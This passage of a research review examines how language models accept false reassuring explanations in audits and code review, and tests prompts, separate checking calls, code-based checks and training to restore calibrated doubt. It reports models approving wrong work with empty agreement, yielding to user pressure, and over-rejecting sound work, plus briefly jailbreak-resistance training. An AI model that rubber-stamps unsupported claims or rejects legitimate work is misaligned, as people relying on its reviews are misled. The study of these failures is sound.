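A model may also notice that something is wrong without being able to say what. If the clerk then offers an explanation, the model has no explanation of its own to compare it with. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory of persuasion likewise assumes an audience that cannot think of its own interpretations.

Models often notice a problem but can't explain it. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces a test called Elenchos, in which a model compares a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a small set of rules for defining and applying functions), with a second version whose rules the experimenters may have altered. The model has to decide whether anything has changed and, if so, which rules would explain the difference in behavior.

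The models often recognized that the system had changed but struggled to identify the altered rules. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of the changes. Preliminary results suggest that letting the models reason more helped only modestly. Incomplete explanations could also be a problem in an audit, because explaining one anomaly may lead a reviewer to stop looking for the cause of another.

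Models reading data from industrial sensors had similar difficulty. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) compared small language models with a conventional detection program on 260 incidents. The cause could be a change in the industrial process, a failing instrument or data corrupted in transit from the instrument. The best language model, given the program's evidence but not its verdict, named the correct cause in 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the program. A model with about ten times as many parameters as the smallest did no better.

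The gap was largest for corrupted data. The program identified all 100 of these incidents, while the language models identified between 20 and 57, even when the evidence listed values outside the permitted range. The models more often attributed the incidents to a failing instrument. Given only the raw readings, two of them gave this familiar explanation for all but one or two of the 260 incidents, although no one had suggested it.

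Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model about it. Models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and they tended to name common, concrete concepts instead. Here too, models settled on something familiar, although identifying an inserted concept is a very different task from judging a suspicious payment.

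The gap between detection and explanation is therefore well supported. But there is little evidence that it makes justifications persuasive, because none of these experiments offered the models a false innocent explanation. The closest support comes from Gogleva and colleagues, whose models chose the right fault much more often when the records listed what to expect under each rival fault. But those models already had the rival explanations and lacked only those predictions.

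A direct test would put the same false note in every faulty file and vary whether the file also mentions another possible cause, such as a clerk paying one invoice twice. If the note is persuasive because the file offers no other explanation, models should clear fewer faulty files when the other cause is mentioned. The test would also need sound files with true notes, because mentioning a possible double payment could make a model clear fewer files whether or not they are faulty.

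## Which prompts and working procedures restore doubt?

If models accept assurances because they don't check them, the easiest remedy is to tell them to check. Liu and Gao tried this and several other remedies with deepseek-chat, changing only how the model received the notes about each function. None of these remedies changes the model's weights, so anyone who uses a model can adopt them.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much each remedy raised the share of faulty functions the model flagged when the notes contained false assurances. Where there are two figures, the second comes from new functions not used to choose the remedy.

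| Remedy | What changes | Gain in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting | The model must quote the code before it relies on a note | +11 |
| Recasting | Each assurance becomes a claim "to verify" | +18, then +8 |
| Removing assurances | The model sees only the warnings | None |
| Showing the source | The cited line of code appears beside the note | None |
| Checking and withholding | A separate call checks each claim, and the audit omits the refuted ones | +6 |
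| Checking and showing | A separate call checks each claim, and the audit lists the refuted ones as contradicted | +13, then +12 |
| Committing first | The model gives a verdict before it sees any notes | +5 |
| Committing, then checking and showing | The model gives a verdict first, then sees the checked notes | +6 |

### Instructions to doubt the notes

Recasting the assurances as claims to verify takes the least effort. The original notes introduced each assurance with "holds here", which Liu and Gao replaced with "to verify: the tool reports". On the 83 faulty functions in their first sample, this raised detection from 64% to 82%. The model caught 16 functions it had previously missed and missed one it had previously caught, a split that would very rarely occur by chance.

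The gain shrank when Liu and Gao repeated the test on 66 new functions. The model caught ten more and lost five, a net gain of 8 points that chance could easily produce (p = 0.30). False assurances had also done slightly less harm in this sample, so there was less to recover. But they mainly attribute the smaller gain to how they chose the remedy. They had earlier tried four remedies on the same set of functions and kept the best, and the best of several results is usually partly luck. Recasting may still help a little, since 66 functions are too few to rule that out.

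Removing the assurances did not help at all, which is surprising if the false ones were misleading the model. This may be because part of the original drop came from the loss of true warnings, which removing the assurances does not restore. When the notes were true, removing the assurances lowered detection by 10 points.

A checklist can make a model less suspicious. In an early experiment with 30 pairs of functions, deepseek-chat judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and in 11 with the analyser's facts. When Liu and Gao turned those facts into a checklist, the model got only five or six pairs right, because it judged more functions safe after completing the list. When asked to reconsider its verdicts in light of the warnings, it got nine pairs right, and five of the seven verdicts it changed were new false alarms. These differences are uncertain with so few pairs, but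 the two procedures erred in opposite directions and neither improved on the plain audit.

### Checking each claim in a separate call

The best-supported remedy uses two calls to the model. The first provides the function and the analyser's claims without asking whether the function is safe. The model marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quotes the line of code that decides it. The second call requests the audit. It includes the confirmed claims, marks the unclear ones as unconfirmed, and lists the refuted ones under a heading with an instruction not to rely on them.

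This remedy did best of the four tried on a development sample, raising detection from 59% to 72%. After their experience with recasting, Liu and Gao settled on the procedure and their prediction before running it once on 300 new pairs. On the 141 faulty functions with false assurances, detection rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002). The model caught 23 functions it had previously missed and missed six it had previously caught. The number of answers that disputed a note rose from 56 to 114.

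When the notes were true, the procedure did not change the share of correct verdicts on 338 functions, some faulty and some repaired. This suggests that it did not simply make the model flag more code, although extra detections and extra false alarms could have canceled each other out.

The same procedure helped qwen-plus less. Its detection rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance (p = 0.13), and the share of its answers that disputed a note did not increase. With true notes, its detection rate for faulty functions fell by 5 points, which could also be chance. If both figures are accurate, the procedure would help qwen-plus catch more faults overall only if at least 45% of the faulty functions came with a false assurance.

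Errors in the checking call could cause such a loss, because the second call would then list a real fault among the contradicted claims. In a separate test, deepseek-chat wrongly refuted 45% of the true warnings it checked.

Showing the model the claims that the audit refuted gained 13 points on the development sample, while withholding them gained 6. This may be because withholding a false assurance that a check exists only removes a falsehood, whereas showing it as refuted also lets the model see that the check is missing and where the fault may be.

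The procedure resembles corroboration in an audit because support for a claim has to come from the code, not from the analyser that made the claim. It doubles the number of calls, although the checking call returns only a short list.

A second reader can approve a solution without really checking it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) examined systems in which one model solves a problem and another reviews the solution. The weakest reviewer often restated the solution in polished language and approved it. In one case it endorsed an answer of 6 when the correct answer was 133. Other reviews reported errors in correct work. Asking the reviewer for a verdict and a quotation on each claim makes empty approval harder, but a weak model could still quote an irrelevant line.

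### Deciding before reading the explanation

A model can audit the function and give a verdict before it sees the notes, much as an auditor can write down the expected balance before looking at the client's figure. The model then receives the notes, with a warning that the tool is sometimes wrong and an instruction to keep its verdict unless a note it has confirmed in the code gives a concrete reason to change it.

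On the development sample, this was the only remedy that made true notes useful. It raised the share of correct verdicts by 5 points when the model saw all the true notes (p = 0.023). It helped about as much against false assurances, but far less than checking and showing did. Combining the two remedies did not add their gains together. Liu and Gao did not test this remedy on new functions. Some of the benefit may have come from the warning about the tool rather than from the timing.

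Committing first might do little against false assurances because there is often no correct finding to preserve. Without notes, deepseek-chat caught only 45% of the faulty functions in the first sample. An early verdict can also make a mistake harder to correct. In Ni's experiment, a model was much less likely to accept a correction when it could see its own wrong answer.

A related remedy is to hide earlier opinions from later readers. In *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o played several doctors who saw the same fictional child in turn and wrote notes in a shared medical record. The child had suddenly developed severe psychiatric symptoms after an infection, and the doctors had to judge whether the infection was the cause. Early notes strongly influenced later doctors, even when later evidence contradicted the notes. Hiding the early notes reduced this effect, but Moore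 and colleagues don't say by how much.

They also found that beliefs shifted most reliably when someone pointed out a contradiction and the doctor had to address it. But the experiment used one invented case, and real specialists disagree about whether infections cause such symptoms, so the results can't show whether a change of mind made the doctor more accurate. The simulated pediatrician also ended up convinced, instead of neutral, after reading an invented bulletin in which a professional body only recognized the syndrome as a research topic. Hiding one kind of influential text therefore doesn't protect a model from another.

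Hiding notes requires no additional calls, and a simulation of 15 visits cost about $0.69. The drawback is that the model loses the information in the hidden notes. For the foundry, a reviewer could limit this loss by withholding the clerk's note only until the model had worked out the expected payments and listed possible causes for the difference.

Longer reasoning may not have the same effect. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number mentioned earlier. More reasoning did not reduce it. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced it on all five test items, but the reduction was small and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

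### Extracting facts and checking them in code

Ordinary code can make part of the judgment, so that a reassuring remark can't influence that part. Balakavi compared this approach with simpler methods on the 100 sales calls. GPT-4o mini had to identify the problems with each deal from four options: the budget, the buyer's authority, the buyer's need and the timeline. An answer counted as exactly right only if it listed every actual problem and no others.

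| Method | Exactly right | Every true fault, plus a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the call | 41% | 17% |
| Transcript and company records | 18% | 49% |
| The same, with a conservative prompt | 11% | 51% |
| Model extracts facts, code checks them | 85% | 1% |

The records contained the prices and installation times missing from the transcript. With them, the share of answers that listed every true fault rose from 58% to 67%, but almost three-quarters of those answers now listed a false one too. Balakavi describes this as a swing from believing every claim to distrusting every case. The conservative prompt did not fix the over-flagging, and the share of answers that listed every true fault fell back to 62%.

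GPT-4o made the same kind of error. When it received the records, its correct answers on the 27 deals where the buyer lacked authority fell from 25 to 8, although the records concerned prices and installation. It added false budget and timeline faults to answers it had previously got right.

In the last method, the model reads the transcript and fills in a form with the products, quantities, stated budget and required delivery time. It also judges authority and need. Code then looks up the prices, multiplies them by the quantities, compares the total with the budget, and works out the installation time from the number of units. In one example, a customer wants nine units within a day and has about $4,000 to spend. At $599.99 each, the units cost $5,399.91, and company policy allows three days to install nine units. The code reports both problems. The form has no field for the representative's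 remark that the order "fits your budget", so the remark can't affect the calculation.

Depending on the model, this method caught 25 to 28 of the 31 deals in which the representative's claims contradicted the records. Balakavi tested whether the form or the code made the difference by giving models the price catalog, having them complete the same form, and comparing their budget and timeline judgments with the code's.

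| Model | Exactly right when the model compares | Exactly right when code compares |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 43% | 85% |
| o3-mini | 62% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 80% |

The form alone barely helped GPT-4o mini, and the code accounted for the whole gain. Code helps less when a model already does the arithmetic well. In three runs with Claude Sonnet 5, the gain was only 2 to 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance with 100 calls. For o3-mini and GPT-5, code helped mainly because it did not flag sound deals as faulty.

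The method also failed on a second task. Before writing any code, Balakavi predicted that it would reach at least 85% at identifying which company rule a price quote had broken. The best rule Balakavi could construct got about 68% right. Three quotes each listed 20 units of a product with a limit of 15, and nothing else in the available facts distinguished them, but the answer key labeled one compliant, one a breach of the quantity limit, and one a missing bundle. Code needs an exact policy and inputs that determine how it applies.

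A programmer can still encode an exact policy incorrectly. Reading the installation thresholds in the wrong direction lowered the score by about 50 points on the calls used for development. The model can also extract a wrong figure, and the code will then produce a definite but wrong answer. If a product is missing from the catalog, the code does not flag the budget, which avoids a false alarm but may clear a deal that nobody has priced.

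The method is cheap when it works. Balakavi estimates $0.0002 for a query that needs one small model call, compared with $0.08 for an agent that makes six calls to GPT-5. The equivalent in an audit is calculating an independent expectation from the contract. Someone else still has to judge the quality of an explanation.

### Suspicion of sound cases

Other procedures also make models doubt sound work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asking a reviewer model to explain its verdict and propose a fix increased the share of correct programs it rejected by 5.4 percentage points. An earlier study found an increase of 18.8 points. Many of the rejected programs that were counted as correct were actually defective, so the true increase may be even smaller than 5.4 points.

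Detailed records of how someone reached a recommendation can have a larger effect. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models decided whether to accept recommendations that came with or without such records. One Qwen model rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when it saw no record, and 96% when it saw the most detailed record, which included a flawed verification. The rejection rates of two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The models' ability to tell correct work from incorrect work did not fall sharply, so the records mainly made them more likely to reject recommendations. Some extra suspicion was reasonable because the verification was flawed.

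The effect of a structured review prompt can vary by model and subject. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured how often a panel judged a reviewer's objections to clean scientific papers to be clearly false. On astrophysics papers, a structured prompt lowered the share of clearly false objections from 8.7% to 3.4% for GPT-5.5 but raised it from 1.0% to 5.2% for Claude.

With the structured prompt, GPT-5.5 made nine false objections to machine-learning papers instead of 12. But its total objections fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. The choice of prompt therefore depends on whether the aim is to make fewer false objections or to make each objection more reliable.

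### Leaving an item open

Reviewers sometimes flag correct work because they treat missing evidence as proof of an error. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system that checks scientific papers, at first flagged 157 of 528 correct numbers. Most of the 157 were missing from the list of known values it checked against. Its developers changed it to pass unclear cases to a person instead of calling them wrong, and to reread tables it had skipped. This reduced the flags on correct numbers to 47, and the system still flagged the one real error. With only one real error, the test can't show whether these changes would make the system miss others.

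Passing a case to a person is like escalation in auditing, where an auditor refers a matter to someone more senior. Wang included this option in the reply format, so the models could refer the finance chief's job hint upward instead of only accepting or rejecting the request. How often they did so varied widely. After that hint, Claude Opus 5.5 escalated every time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 37% of trials, and Granite 4.2 in one of 32. When the engagement partner hinted at a promotion instead, the three GPT-6 models escalated in 72% of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

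Wang proposes giving models a direct way to escalate concerns to a person or another model, and preventing users from turning escalation off with a prompt. Neither proposal has been tested in an experiment yet. The foundry's clerk did not offer anyone a job, so a model that escalates mainly in response to inducements might not escalate the missing amendment. A written rule to escalate every unconfirmed explanation would apply whether or not the model found the explanation suspicious.

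### Records of belief and rules for evidence

In long tasks, a model may also accept an explanation early and build on it for hours. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, made an agent keep a permanent record of its hypotheses. The agent enters each hypothesis with a probability and attaches evidence as it works. It may change the probability only when it attaches evidence that it certifies as trustworthy. It can call a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below, and it must give a reason for shelving one in between.

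Takahara and Mizoguchi tested this on questions about crystal structures, using GPT-5.5 with three runs per condition. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating a belief, while the agent with the record usually updated a belief after new evidence. The design partly explains this difference, because the new tool prompts the agent for a probability whenever it attaches evidence, and the planning agent had no such tool. The researchers did not measure whether the record made the conclusions more accurate.

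The agent also judges its own evidence, so if the model believes the clerk, it could accept the note as valid evidence and lower its suspicion. None of the hypotheses that started above 0.7 was refuted, which could mean that they were good or that the agent didn't test them hard enough. Weaker models struggled with the procedure. GPT-5.4 mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved, and in one run GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and never attached evidence to any.

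A record of this kind would list "an amendment moved the payment" and "the clerk paid one invoice twice" side by side, each with its own evidence, so the model would have a rival explanation in view when it judged the note. A later reader could also see when the model became less suspicious and why, as a reviewer can in an auditor's working papers.

Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE-PIEVO*, set stricter rules for which evidence may change a belief. Their agents search for better molecules and materials, and a surprising result may reveal a real discovery or a faulty measurement. A result must pass three checks in turn:

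1. The agent repeats the measurement with the same source. If the results agree, the agent may use the finding to guide its search.
2. It measures again with an independent source. If those results agree, the agent may propose a new principle.
3. An independent evaluator tests the principle on new cases. The agent accepts it only after two supporting results and no contradicting ones, and withdraws it if a contradiction appears later.

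Most of the benefit came from the second and third checks. With all the rules in place, the false revision rate was 4.8%. It rose to 45.8% when the agent counted a repeat from the same source as independent, and to 34.5% when it skipped the new cases. With the full procedure, the agent recognized 92.4% of the real effects.

Li, Pu and colleagues also report perfect results in tests with artificial faults and discoveries, but they designed those faults to fail one of the checks and made the real effects large enough to pass. The results from other research agents are more informative. They added the rules to three such agents and compared them with a prompt that asked the agent to review its own work. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the figures were:

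| Version | False evidence accepted | Text processed (tokens) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 18,800 | 64 seconds |
| With self-review | 26.8% | 25,400 | 85 seconds |
| With the evidence rules | 9.6% | 29,200 | 98 seconds |

Following the rules took about 15% more text than self-review and prevented far more errors, but it can slow discovery when the evidence is mostly reliable. In one comparison with a small budget, adding only the rules to an existing agent lowered the quality of its best solutions from 65% to 61% of a reference value.

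In an audit, the rules should apply to the explanation. The foundry's own copy of the contract could be the independent source, and the next quarter's payments would be the new case.

Li, Pu and colleagues also derive how sure an agent should be before it changes its mind. In the terms of the foundry case:

accept the explanation if P(explanation is true) > cost of a false acceptance ÷ (cost of a false acceptance + cost of an unnecessary delay)

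If a false acceptance costs nine times as much as a delay, the reviewer should be more than 90% sure. On the earlier figures, an account with the clerk's note alone has a 77% chance of being sound, so the item stays open. With a signed amendment on file, the chance is 97% and the reviewer can clear it. (This treats the explanation as true whenever the account is sound.)

### The foundry's payments, step by step

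The manufacturer could combine separate verification, which has the best experimental support, with a small calculation in code.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Audit counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code calculates the expected payment | Contract and ledger | $48,000 due, $96,000 paid | Independent expectation |
| A first call checks the clerk's claims | Note, contract folder and ledger | No amendment found, new payment date unconfirmed | Corroboration |
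| A second call judges the payments | Ledger, calculation and checked claims | Item open, with a request for the foundry's copy | Evaluation of the evidence |
| A person receives the open item | The request and the quoted records | A reply from the foundry, or a wider review | Escalation |

The first call should split the note into separate claims, such as "a contract amendment exists" and "it brought the next instalment forward". For each claim, the model has to quote the record that confirms or refutes it, and the clerk's own words can't count as support. If the file contained a genuine amendment, the model could quote its date and payment terms, and the second call could clear the payments.

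This case is harder than the ones in the experiment, where reading the function was enough to refute a false note. Here the file contains no amendment, which disproves the clerk's claim only if the folder is supposed to contain every amendment. Otherwise the claim is unclear. But answering only "unclear" would leave out useful information, because on the earlier figures a search that finds no amendment raises suspicion from 23% to 73%. The output of the first call should therefore include where the model searched and what it didn't find.

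In the earlier example, 1,172 accounts had an extra payment and a plausible explanation, and 270 of them were misstated. A reviewer who accepted every explanation would miss all 270. If the checking call never made a mistake, the procedure would clear the 839 accounts with an amendment on file, including 27 misstated ones. It would leave the other 333 open, and about 73% of those would be misstated.

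A real model will make mistakes. When deepseek-chat checked assurances about code, it confirmed 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. If a model confirmed true and false amendments at those rates, and the second call cleared only accounts with a confirmed amendment, the procedure would miss about 49 misstated accounts instead of 27. It would leave about 380 accounts open, 58% of them misstated, and someone would have to contact the supplier for each one. The manufacturer would also pay for 2,344 model calls instead of 1,172.

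## Can training produce calibrated doubt?

Prompts and checking procedures help only when somebody uses them. Training changes the model itself, so it could make a model doubt the right cases under any prompt. To do that, training has to reward the model both for keeping a correct finding when the justification against it is poor and for giving up a wrong finding when the justification is good.

In the foundry's case, the payments may be faulty or sound, and the clerk's explanation may have support or not:

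| Payments | Support for the explanation | Warranted response | Model that never gives way | Model that always gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | The clerk's word only | Keep the flag | Right | Wrong |
| Sound | Genuine amendment | Drop the flag | Wrong | Right |
| Sound | The clerk's word only | Leave the item open | Right | Wrong |
| Faulty | Skilful forgery | Drop the flag | Wrong | Right |

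If training includes only faulty payments with unsupported notes, a model that never drops its suspicion gets a perfect score without learning to read an amendment. Adding an equal number of sound payments with genuine amendments halves that score. The model can then do better only by checking whether each explanation is supported.

Rewarding correct verdicts isn't enough either. On the earlier figures, 77% of accounts with an extra payment and a plausible note are sound, so a model that sees only the note would learn to clear them all if it earned one point per correct verdict. Training must penalize a missed misstatement more than an unnecessary delay, or reward the model for stating an accurate probability.

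### Training on good and bad persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on both kinds of argument. They had two small models debate trivia questions. One model argued from logic, emotion or its own credibility, and the other replied twice, once with instructions to be receptive and once with instructions to resist. Each reply started a separate branch of the conversation.

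The researchers scored a reply by counting the correct answers in it and in everything that followed from it. When two replies to the same message gave different answers, the higher-scoring one became the preferred example. They then used preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply more probable and the other less probable. They balanced the data between cases where the model should resist and those where it should accept.

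For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind of case. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B on new trivia debates:

| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 69% | 75% |

After training only on resistance, this model accepted almost no useful corrections. The training also didn't help it keep correct answers, apparently because some runs taught it to refuse to answer. The smaller Mistral 7B resisted more, as expected. It kept 65% of its correct answers instead of 25%, but accepted only 22% of corrections instead of 66%.

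Balanced training made Llama better at telling good challenges from bad ones. Its d′ rose from about 0.4 to 1.3, by the same rough calculation used for Kim and Khashabi's challenges.

However, the trained model seems to judge challenges by how plausible they are. In an 8B version, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether the model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the rival answer. Judging by plausibility works for trivia because a model has read many of the facts, so true answers tend to look plausible to it. The clerk's note looks plausible whether or not it is true, so a model that judges this way could accept it.

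Later work has balanced the data more simply. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) makes two examples from each trivia question. In one, the user is wrong and the preferred reply disagrees. In the other, the user is right and the preferred reply agrees, which keeps the model from learning to disagree with everyone.

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tried to separate pressure from evidence. For each question, they prepared two passages supporting opposite conclusions, and the user pressed for the same conclusion whichever passage the model was given. They rewarded the model for staying close to the answer it gave from the same passage without pressure.

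Answers drifted less under pressure and followed the passages more closely, but the changes were small. For Mistral 7B on factual questions, drift fell from 0.049 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and agreement with the answer given without pressure rose from 0.087 to 0.119. The method also assumes that the passage is trustworthy. Since the clerk's note is part of the file, a model trained this way might treat it as evidence to follow.

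Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small models with either a bare challenge to a correct answer or a reference note that corrected a wrong one. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B only to resist challenges on a fact-checking task, it abandoned correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also used the reference notes to correct its mistakes 54 points less often. When they trained it on both kinds of case, it abandoned correct answers 26 points less often and made no fewer corrections. Training on both doesn't always prevent stubbornness, however.

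This joint training failed to improve both abilities in seven of the 16 combinations of four models and four question sets. Three of the seven involved Qwen3 8B, which seldom gave in even before training. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviors, which may explain why training one often changes the other. Shapira and colleagues saw a similar link without training. Prompts and other measures against agreement with users also affected how readily models accepted correct information.

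The link between giving in and self-correction may be weaker when models can reason at length. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the two behave like a single tendency to change the answer when a model cannot finish its reasoning. When it has enough room, they become distinct tendencies, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Experiments with short answers may therefore overstate how much useful updating a model must lose to become more resistant.

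### Learning which sources to believe

Even balanced training can fail to teach a model to judge whether a source deserves belief. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to resist bare pressure and to accept testimony that came with a reason. They then tested it on identically worded claims from two sources, one described as reliable and the other as right only half the time, which made its claims worthless.

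| Weight on accepting testimony | Followed the reliable source | Rejected the worthless source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% |
| No training | 67% | 52% |

Changing the weight made the model more or less trusting of both sources. Every trained version was worse at telling them apart than the untrained model.

Yang and Yeung then trained the model on examples where the right response depended on the source's reliability. Suppose a model believes its answer with probability p, and a source that is right with probability r contradicts it. If there are only two possible answers, Bayes' rule gives:

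odds of the model's answer afterwards = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r

The model should switch when these odds fall below 1, which happens when r is greater than p. If a model is 80% sure and a source that is right 75% of the time disagrees, its confidence falls only to 57%, so it should keep its answer. If the source is right 90% of the time, the model's confidence falls to 31%, and it should switch.

Preference optimization on such examples raised the share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%. The untrained model reached 72% with the rule in its prompt. Training the model only to imitate the correct responses, without contrasting them with wrong ones, produced 50% correct decisions. Preference optimization also raised the share for Llama 3.1 8B, from 60% to 87%.

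But the model had learned to trust what a source said about its own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted the source's figure, the trained model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the untrained model. A clerk could exploit this by adding "my entries are 95% accurate" to the note. Training had improved the model's calculation but made it worse at using independent evidence. Yang and Yeung suggest that training would have to include cases where audits contradict sources' claims, which they haven't tried.

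### The same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training instead teaches a model to ignore a misleading cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed it further in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They recorded a model's answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They then added a remark in which the user favored a wrong option, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway.

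On new questions, this training raised the share of cases where Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer from 68% to 80%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86% to 89%, and neither model's ordinary accuracy changed much. A version that matched the model's internal activity instead of its answers had similar effects on sycophancy. Training Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced its ordinary accuracy from 90% to 66%.

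The method works well when the cue is irrelevant, but the clerk's note may be true. A model trained to give the same verdict with and without notes would also ignore a note that correctly identified an amendment. The sycophancy tests can't detect this problem, because the user's suggestion in them was always wrong.

Consistency training also depends on the model's original answers being correct. Without notes, deepseek-chat missed more than half of the faulty functions in Liu and Gao's first sample, so unfiltered training could teach it to repeat those mistakes. Developers would need to know which verdicts were correct and train only on those.

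The same method made a model too suspicious in a related experiment on harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. Consistency training reduced the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 68% to 3%. But the trained model answered only 73% of a set of harmless requests that resembled attacks, down from 98% before training. Irpan and colleagues attribute this partly to how they chose among the trained versions, and they expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help.

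For the foundry, developers could apply consistency training only to empty assurances such as "checked, fine", and combine it with examples in which a genuine amendment changes the verdict. Irpan and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model that can state a probability doesn't have to choose between accusing the clerk and clearing the payments. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both an answer and its confidence in that answer. The reward was:

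reward = C − (q − C)²

Here C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence accurately.

If the model has only the clerk's note to go on, the payments have a 77% chance of being sound. Answering "sound" with 77% confidence scores 0.59 on average, while answering "sound" with certainty scores 0.54. Answering "misstated" with 23% confidence scores only 0.05. The model does best by calling the payments sound while reporting a 23% chance that they aren't. A company could then investigate any account whose reported chance of misstatement exceeds a threshold it sets.

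Other penalties for inaccurate confidence can favor wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct would score about −0.07 on average. A model could score 0 instead by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions, after removing some or all of the passages needed to answer many of them. The model was 62% accurate, compared with 63% for one trained only for correct answers. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model. On other question sets, its error was lower than the other model's (0.21 compared with 0.46) but still considerable.

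The model's confidence also helped somewhat to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one had the higher confidence about 69% of the time. For the model trained only on correctness, the figure was 50%, no better than chance.

The missing passages resemble the missing amendment in the foundry's file. But nobody in the experiment vouched for a wrong answer, so it can't show whether a false assurance would distort the model's confidence. Training on ledgers would also require a realistic mix of notes. If half the accounts with plausible notes were misstated in training but only 23% were in practice, the model would probably be too suspicious.

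### Practice at finding counterevidence

A model could also learn to look for evidence against its current explanation. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in eleven models with a number game. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, then proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit. If it sees 2, 4 and 6, guesses "even numbers" and tests only even numbers, it may never discover that the rule is "increasing numbers".

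The models often chose tests that could only confirm their guess, and models that did this more tended to find the rule less often. Two instructions developed for people, one of which was to test the opposite of some feature of the last example, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models to propose the same kinds of tests without being instructed to.

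| Qwen3 32B | Number game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 57% |
| With the instruction | 61% | 86% |
| After training, without the instruction | 64% | 77% |

In the new game, the model had to work out which objects activated a machine, a task it had not been trained on. The habit therefore carried over, although the instruction still worked better there. For the smaller Qwen3 8B, training on its own tests raised success in the new game only from 32% to 34%, which could be chance.

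A reviewer with this habit might check the foundry's next quarterly payment, which could show that the clerk was wrong. But the games always gave truthful feedback, and nobody offered the model a false explanation.

In *AVCORP*, named after its collection of annotated games, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge people who might be lying. They used Avalon, a game in which two of five players secretly sabotage missions and the others try to identify them. A failed mission is an anomaly, and the discussion afterwards contains both honest explanations and false ones.

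Language models wrote the dialogue and an honest investigator's reasoning. For each of the other four players, the investigator wrote one explanation assuming the player was honest and another assuming the player was a saboteur. It then rated its suspicion of the player and described what the player believed. For strong suspects, it also considered what they wanted others to believe. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B to imitate this reasoning, then rewarded the model's own attempts.

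The results depended on what the training rewarded. The table shows how often the model named exactly the two saboteurs in 25 new games, averaged over three training runs. Without training, it did so in 24% of games.

| Training | First set of rewards | Revised rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 36% | 39% |
| Imitation, then rewards | 33% | 64% |

The first set of rewards gave points for writing both explanations and for rating the saboteurs as strong suspects. A model could earn those points by writing any two explanations and suspecting everyone. The revised rewards depended on whether the model chose the right explanation for each player and rated saboteurs as more suspicious than honest players.

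A version that also learned to name each speaker's tactics identified both saboteurs in 18 of the 25 games, as many as Claude Opus 5.5, but this was a single training run. On 20 games played by humans, the revised-reward version in the table identified both saboteurs in 40% of games, the same as before training, although its suspicions in individual rounds improved.

Saad and colleagues have not tested the model outside Avalon. In Avalon, half of the players it judges are saboteurs, while only 5% of accounts in the foundry example are misstated. A model that still expected half of all speakers to be lying would doubt far too many clerks.

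### From quizzes to real files

None of these experiments trained a model on ledgers, programs or datasets in which a note explained away an anomaly. They also differ in whether they tested both resistance and acceptance:

| Method | Tested on | Misleading claims | Good reasons to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced persuasion | Trivia and commonsense questions | Yes | Yes |
| Stated reliability | Artificial evidence problems | Yes | Yes |
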